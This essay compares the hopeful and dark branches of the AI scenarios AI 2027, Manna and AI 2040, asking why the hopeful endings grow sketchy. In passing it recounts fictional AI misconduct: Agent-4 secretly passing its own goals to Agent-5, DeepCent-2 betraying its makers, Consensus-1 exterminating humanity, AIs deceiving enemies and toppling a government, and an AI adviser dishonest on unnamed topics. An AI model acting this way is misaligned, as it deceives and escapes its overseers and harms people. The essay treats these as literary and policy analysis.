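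The main comparison is between group 4 and the groups that read one ending. If the contrast effect applies, group 4 will be more optimistic about slowing down than group 3 and more pessimistic about racing than group 2. Group 4 may also assign fewer committees to the two results that *AI 2027* omits. Asking participants for the lowest and highest plausible figures for each choice would show whether the second ending widened their uncertainty. Group 5 would show whether a sentence about the odds corrects any of these effects.

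Nobody can yet score a forecast about superintelligence, but the researchers could add ten questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether Congress will pass a particular AI bill. They could score each answer by its squared error, where lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens gets (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. This would test whether reading the scenario improves forecasts at all, though someone could predict next year's laws well and still be wrong about 2030.

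The researchers could measure motivation by offering each person a small bonus and letting them donate some of it to a group working on AI policy. They could also offer to send a message to the person's representative, for or against a slowdown. Both would measure motivation better than asking people what they intend to do. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

The experiment would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. Many would not finish such a long text, so the researchers should follow up with those who stop. If the most frightened readers abandon the race ending halfway through, the final survey will understate how frightening it is.

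## Whether the hopeful branch is sketchier, and why

In an experiment like that, people who read only the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would need much more time than people who read only the race ending. The slowdown ending, which is the hopeful one, has about 8,400 words, and the race ending has about 4,800. In *Manna*, the hopeful Australian part is also longer than the American part. Both hopeful branches become sketchy, but only in certain places.

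### Counting the words

*AI 2027* puts some of its background in expandable boxes, so the table gives each ending's length with and without them. The lengths are estimated from character counts.

| Ending | Words with boxes | Words without boxes | Words from 2029 on, without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4,800 | 3,200 | 790 |
| Slowdown | 8,400 | 5,200 | 550 |

Some of the material in the boxes doesn't advance the story. One box, on how quickly robots could build more robots, appears almost word for word in both endings. Another, in the slowdown ending, has more than 400 words on four ways for America and China to check that the other is keeping a deal (spying, switching off the chips, fitting them with monitoring devices, and using AI lie detectors), but the diplomats do nothing afterwards.

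The slowdown ending also becomes much less detailed after the presidential election of November 2028. Its main text averages more than 300 words a month for the fourteen months before the election, but only about 23 words a month for the two years after it. In those two years, cities become clean, the investor Peter Thiel gets a flying car, and people settle the solar system. The last sentence vaguely describes the coming age as "unimaginably amazing in almost every way but more familiar in some".

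The race ending of *AI 2027* gives a quarter of its main text to the years from 2029 on, compared with about a tenth in the slowdown ending, and its details are more specific. By 2035, rings of satellites circle the sun, datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and a memory bank holds the genomes of extinct animals and plants. There are no people in this world. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it Agent-4's version of utopia, and it is the most clearly described utopia in either ending.

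The hopeful half of *Manna* appears to be longer than the dystopian half. The last four chapters, in which Brain introduces Australia and describes Jacob's life there, have about 15,000 words. Chapters two to four have about 8,000, and even if the first chapter were as long as the longest of the others, the American half would have only about 13,000.

### Where the detail runs out

Being short is only one of the four ways a branch can be sketchy. The next table compares each hopeful branch with the darker story or stories beside it.

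| Work | Length | Causal steps | Daily life | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Australia is longer | Australia is thinner | Both are full | Australia is thinner |
| *AI 2027* | Slowdown is longer | Slowdown is fuller until late 2028, then thinner | Both are thin | Slowdown is fuller but leaves the answer open |
| *AI 2040* | Plan A is longer | Plan A is fuller | Plan A is fuller until 2040 | Plan A is fuller until 2040 |

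Brain describes daily life in detail in both branches. In the American dormitory, a single piece of cloth serves as bedspread, sheet and blanket, and each meal has six shifts of fifteen minutes. In Australia, Jacob finds fresh flowers and a basket of fruit in his suite. People with the implant can find their way by following an imaginary golden retriever, or an elf if they prefer.

Brain spends far longer on how a burger chain came to fire people through a headset than on how this society was founded. Linda and Cynthia explain in only about 230 words, many of them prices, how Eric Renson sold a billion shares, bought a large part of a continent and won over the Australians who already lived there.

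Brain says even less about government. When Jacob asks where the rules come from, Linda's answer is 22 words long, in a chapter of more than 3,500 words about the implant. Jacob then spends five weeks learning how the country works. Brain lists seventeen subjects that the lessons cover, including government and voting, but Jacob doesn't pass on anything he learned about either. Brain explains that robots in Australia test a new restaurant by asking 1,000 people whether they are interested, but he doesn't explain how the country passes laws.

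The American half has gaps too, such as the years between the first robots and the dormitories, but the reader learns who is in charge. The rich choose the candidates and control the army, the police robots and the land.

*AI 2040* is the obvious example of a detailed hopeful story. The AI Futures Project gave Plan A seventeen supplements, on subjects from hidden datacentres to economic growth. Its website files three of them under "Speculative Analysis": how to govern space, how AI could improve public reasoning, and how researchers might align superintelligence. The happy ending depends on the last of these, so it still rests partly on speculation.

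### Many steps and long odds

A good outcome often depends on many things going right, and a single failure can be enough to cause a bad one. The race ending mostly requires people to leave Agent-4 alone. In the slowdown ending, at least nine difficult steps have to go right after the vote, so we might expect a writer to skip a few of them.

But nine steps also take longer to describe than one, which is probably part of why the slowdown ending is longer. The number of steps doesn't explain why a hopeful branch would be sketchy overall, though it may explain why some parts are, since a story with more steps is more likely to include one that nobody knows how to take.

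In *AI 2027* that step is alignment. Safer-2 is aligned because it has "a new training method that actually incentivizes the right goals and principles". The researchers' search for this method is a real causal step, and critics have been able to attack it. The method itself is much vaguer. A box on the company's strategy gives what it calls a brief and incomplete list of techniques that might go into it. Nobody had a proven method in 2025, so a more detailed description would have been partly invented.

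The race ending also needs a solution to alignment, because Agent-4 has to pass on its goals to Agent-5. A box in that ending describes four stages. Agent-4 studies tiny neural networks until it understands them, uses what it learns to find more efficient algorithms, works out which methods succeed on larger networks, and applies them to itself. This plan is hardly more detailed than the human one. Readers may forgive this more easily because they don't expect to follow the work of 300,000 superhuman researchers.

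*Manna* also doesn't fit well with the idea that success takes many steps and failure takes one. America reaches the dormitories through a long chain of events, which a strong union or a different Congress might have broken at several points. A single mistake is enough for failure when it can't be undone, such as trusting a misaligned superintelligence.

Authors might also put less work into an outcome they consider unlikely. *AI 2027* seems to support this, as its race ending came first because it seemed most plausible. But the slowdown ending is longer, and the team rewrote it several times. *AI 2040* is a stronger counterexample because it puts the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%, yet is the most detailed hopeful story of the three.

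An author's purpose predicts how detailed an ending is better than the ending's probability does. The AI Futures Project wanted governments to carry out Plan A, so it had to explain how inspectors would find the chips. Brain wanted readers to see that robots could make everyone comfortable, so he explains the economics of free clothing at length. He wasn't asking anyone to set up the Australian society he describes, so he had less need to explain how it would be governed.

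### Futures that have to continue

Extinction makes an ending easier to write, because once Consensus-1 has killed everyone in 2030, there is no human society left to explain. In the slowdown ending people are still alive, so the writer has to explain how they run courts, collect taxes and replace a bad leader.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give more than 500 words to whether the Oversight Committee keeps its power, about as many as the main text gives to all of 2029 and 2030. They leave the answer open but explain who could decide the matter and what might push them either way, so the passage is uncertain rather than sketchy. Brain's 22 words on the rules are sketchy because they don't identify what could go wrong.

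*Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, predicts more bluntly that if companies succeed in aligning AI, power will by default end up with fewer than a hundred people. A writer who believes this can't simply add detail to a hopeful ending, because an accurate account of who rules might turn it into a dystopia.

The dormitories in Brain's America are convenient for a writer in much the same way as extinction, although people there don't go extinct, and only some residents suspect the authorities of putting contraceptives in the river. Burt expects to live and die in the dormitories. His society has stopped making decisions, at least any that involve him, so Brain can describe it once and move on. Australia's citizens supposedly make decisions all the time, so a full account of Australia would need more politics than an account of America, but Brain includes less.

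This explanation fits both stories well and applies to more than extinction. Any outcome that takes away people's choices is easier to describe completely than one that leaves them choices.

### Contentment without quarrels

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, gives three further reasons. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out challenges and conflict, which give people satisfaction and help them form friendships. Even jokes often involve some conflict, because they make fun of somebody.

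*Visualizing Utopia*, a sequel, notes that earlier writers had mostly concentrated on the dullness of utopias. George Orwell, for example, argued in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* that people imagine happiness mainly as a contrast with something worse. His example was the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens, which is convincing because the family is poor and Christmas comes once a year, whereas a permanent Christmas would be harder to enjoy or write about.

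Jacob's life in Australia supports this. After his operation he finishes a course, chooses a house and makes pots. His only argument is a gentle one with Linda about zombies. For most of the Australian half, people explain things to him, which is why it can be so long with so few events.

The lack of conflict also explains why the politics are missing, because we usually learn who has power when people disagree. Readers understand Manna's power over its workers after it fires Steven Canis. They never see an Australian challenge a referee, lose a vote or want the same house by the lake as somebody else. The attacker with the bat is only an example Linda makes up. A page or two in which a citizen disputes a referee's decision would have told us more about Australia than the 3,000-page catalogue Linda carries into the dormitory.

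*AI 2027* stays detailed for about as long as the conflict lasts. During 2028 the committee argues about campaign advice, DeepCent-2 betrays its makers, and the Vice President climbs back in the polls. The treaty and the election settle most of these struggles, and the account then becomes much shorter. When protests bring down the Chinese government in 2030, the story covers the event in two short paragraphs. AIs have planned it so well that hardly anyone seems to resist.

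*AI 2040* stays detailed for longer, and its conflict lasts longer, because America and China spend the 2030s watching each other for signs of cheating. The story ends soon after people hand important decisions to AIs.

In the last two cases, the detail may instead fade because nobody can predict what happens once superintelligence is in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. This must be part of the explanation, but the race ending describes 2029 and 2030 more fully, when its AIs have enemies to deceive and land to take, even though superintelligence arrives four months earlier in that ending.

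Of the explanations, the lack of conflict fits the three works best, though that is a small sample. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy, since a good society can still have quarrels. Karnofsky thinks the most successful utopias today are *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which advanced civilisations keep meeting hostile ones. He points out that this moves most of the action outside the utopia. A story about AI could keep some of it inside by showing, say, two towns that both want the robots to divert the same river.

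### Other people's paradises

Nearly everyone would hate living in a brown room with no window, so Brain can describe one in detail without losing readers. People agree less about what makes a good life. Karnofsky argues that a specific utopia has to emphasise particular ways of living, each of which appeals to only a small part of the population. When everyone in the story seems to live the same way, the place starts to feel totalitarian.

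He gives the example of *Walden Two*, a utopian novel in which people work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music and tennis. Each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, yet he finds himself picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Further details, such as a taboo on saying thank you, make this impression worse.

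Karnofsky also collected utopias from other writers, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most promising ones. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-rated was a fairly abstract world in which people are rich and can do whatever they like if they don't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him, because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia that relied more on government scored very badly. A score below 4 is only a mild failure, since plenty of people might rate their own lives lower, but it fits his view that nobody has found a widely appealing description of utopia.

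He concludes that writers face a dilemma. An abstract utopia that emphasises choice offends few people but is hard to picture, while a concrete one is easy to picture but likely to repel people.

In Brain's story, the orientation for newcomers to Australia tells them to define heaven for themselves, as long as their version doesn't spoil anyone else's or use too many resources. It compares Australia to a lifelong cruise on which one passenger sunbathes, another fishes for bass and a third designs engines. This is close to the kind of utopia that did best in Karnofsky's survey.

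Brain then adds a very concrete detail, an implant that records everything its owner senses. It runs on sugar from the blood, which Linda cheerfully mentions as one reason there are no fat people in Australia. In Karnofsky's terms this is both homogeneous and alien, and many of Brain's readers reacted much as Karnofsky would predict. If Brain had included only the cruise, the Australian half would have been blander and probably more popular.

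Disagreement about the good life explains the complaints about *Manna* better than it explains the gaps. If Brain had been afraid of offending people, he would have been vague about the implant, and perhaps clearer about voting, which most of his readers presumably like. But disagreement helps explain the slowdown ending, which gives part of a sentence each to people who turn to religion, to shopping and to "hippie-style anti-consumerist ideas". The committee asks Safer-3 whether it could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" includes people outside America, but mostly tries to avoid answering.

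Agent-4's utopia doesn't have this problem. It belongs to a single group of AIs with similar goals, and nobody is left to object to it, so a paragraph is enough to describe it.

Karnofsky suspects that people also dislike any world too many steps away from their own, even if it is better. He guesses that most people living a thousand years ago would find a description of today's world horrible. A story could reduce this dislike by changing its world gradually. *AI 2040* goes year by year, and its harshest critics on this point objected mostly to the final jump into space, roughly as Karnofsky would expect.

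### The ten-page request

Detail also gives critics something to attack. The AI Futures Project says that testing its own plan in a long scenario "opens us up to criticism", and thinks this is one reason such tests are rare. People who write a detailed story about a policy they support may discover problems they would rather not publicise. Writing one about a rival's policy takes a lot of work and does little to help win an argument.

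This reason doesn't fit the storytellers very well. Brain had no company or treaty to protect, and readers criticised both what he included and what he left out. The AI Futures Project published its plan anyway, drew dozens of objections and changed its mind about at least one part. The reason might apply better to organisations with more to lose.

Against that background, Kokotajlo and colleagues end *AI 2027* by inviting Anthropic and OpenAI to write a scenario of their own. They ask what success would look like to people more optimistic than they are, and say they would love to see even ten pages, starting in the present or branching off from their own story. Ten pages is roughly the length of the slowdown ending without its boxes, so they are asking for no more than they had already written.

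The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all predicted AGI within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of a "glorious future", but these statements leave out what happens in between. In the PDF edition, *AI 2027* adds that few people have described any plausible path through the arrival of superintelligence.

A useful answer would explain that middle part, including what evidence would convince the company that an AI was safe enough to design its successor, and who would decide. It would explain what the company would do if the evidence was ambiguous and a rival was two months behind, which is the committee's problem in *AI 2027*. It would also explain who could give orders to the finished superintelligence, and who could overrule them.

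Several things a company might publish would not answer the request. A set of principles like OpenBrain's Spec describes how the company wants its AI to behave, but OpenBrain has a Spec in both endings. An essay about the diseases AI could cure describes the reward for success, but people get the cures in the race ending too. A promise to use each AI to help align the next is a real causal step, but it is also part of OpenBrain's strategy, and it works only if the earlier AI is already trustworthy. Readers can quickly test any company's hopeful account by checking whether everything in it could also happen in the race ending.

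In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project complains that the industry has no adequate plan. This is a critic's judgment of the quality of the industry's planning, and it doesn't mean that the companies have written nothing.

A company would understandably hesitate to publish its plan, because regulators could hold it to whatever it wrote and rivals could learn when it planned to slow down. The part about power would be hardest to publish. If a chief executive and a few officials would command the superintelligence for some months, ten clear pages saying so might alarm the public more than publishing nothing would. The public's likely alarm would be a good reason to ask the company to write them.

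### Leaving it to the people who live there

Vagueness can also be reasonable, because the people who will live in a good future should decide what it is like, and they will know more than we do. A writer who settles their religion, family life and the shape of their towns may be describing little more than personal taste. If the story leads governments or companies to aim for that version, a vaguer story would have been better.

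Karnofsky discusses a well-known utopia of this kind from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who lets people decide for themselves how to live. In the framework he proposes, they form voluntary communities, and anyone unhappy in one can leave and start another. Brain's instruction to define heaven for yourself is similar.

But a framework like this needs specific institutions. Somebody has to protect people's rights, enforce their agreements and stop one community from taking over the others. People also need somewhere to go if they leave. Australians in *Manna* can travel the world, and Linda flies to America every year. If she left Australia for good, though, she would be moving to a country that sends people without jobs to the dormitories. Brain doesn't say whether the Project would let her take out the implant first.

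Vagueness about how people live is easier to excuse than vagueness about how they make decisions. A writer can reasonably leave open whether the settlers of the solar system farm, pray or play video games all day, but should still explain how the settlers could change their rules, who could stop the machines, and what would happen to someone who said no. Otherwise we can't tell whether the future is open or whether somebody in the story has already chosen it.

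The slowdown ending has examples of both kinds. It leaves people to find their own way in a world where there is little work, which is fair enough. But AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people are shaping the values that civilisation will take into space, so the question of what is good is soon settled. Most people rely on a superintelligent adviser on their phones, which does its best to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The story doesn't specify the topics or who chose them.
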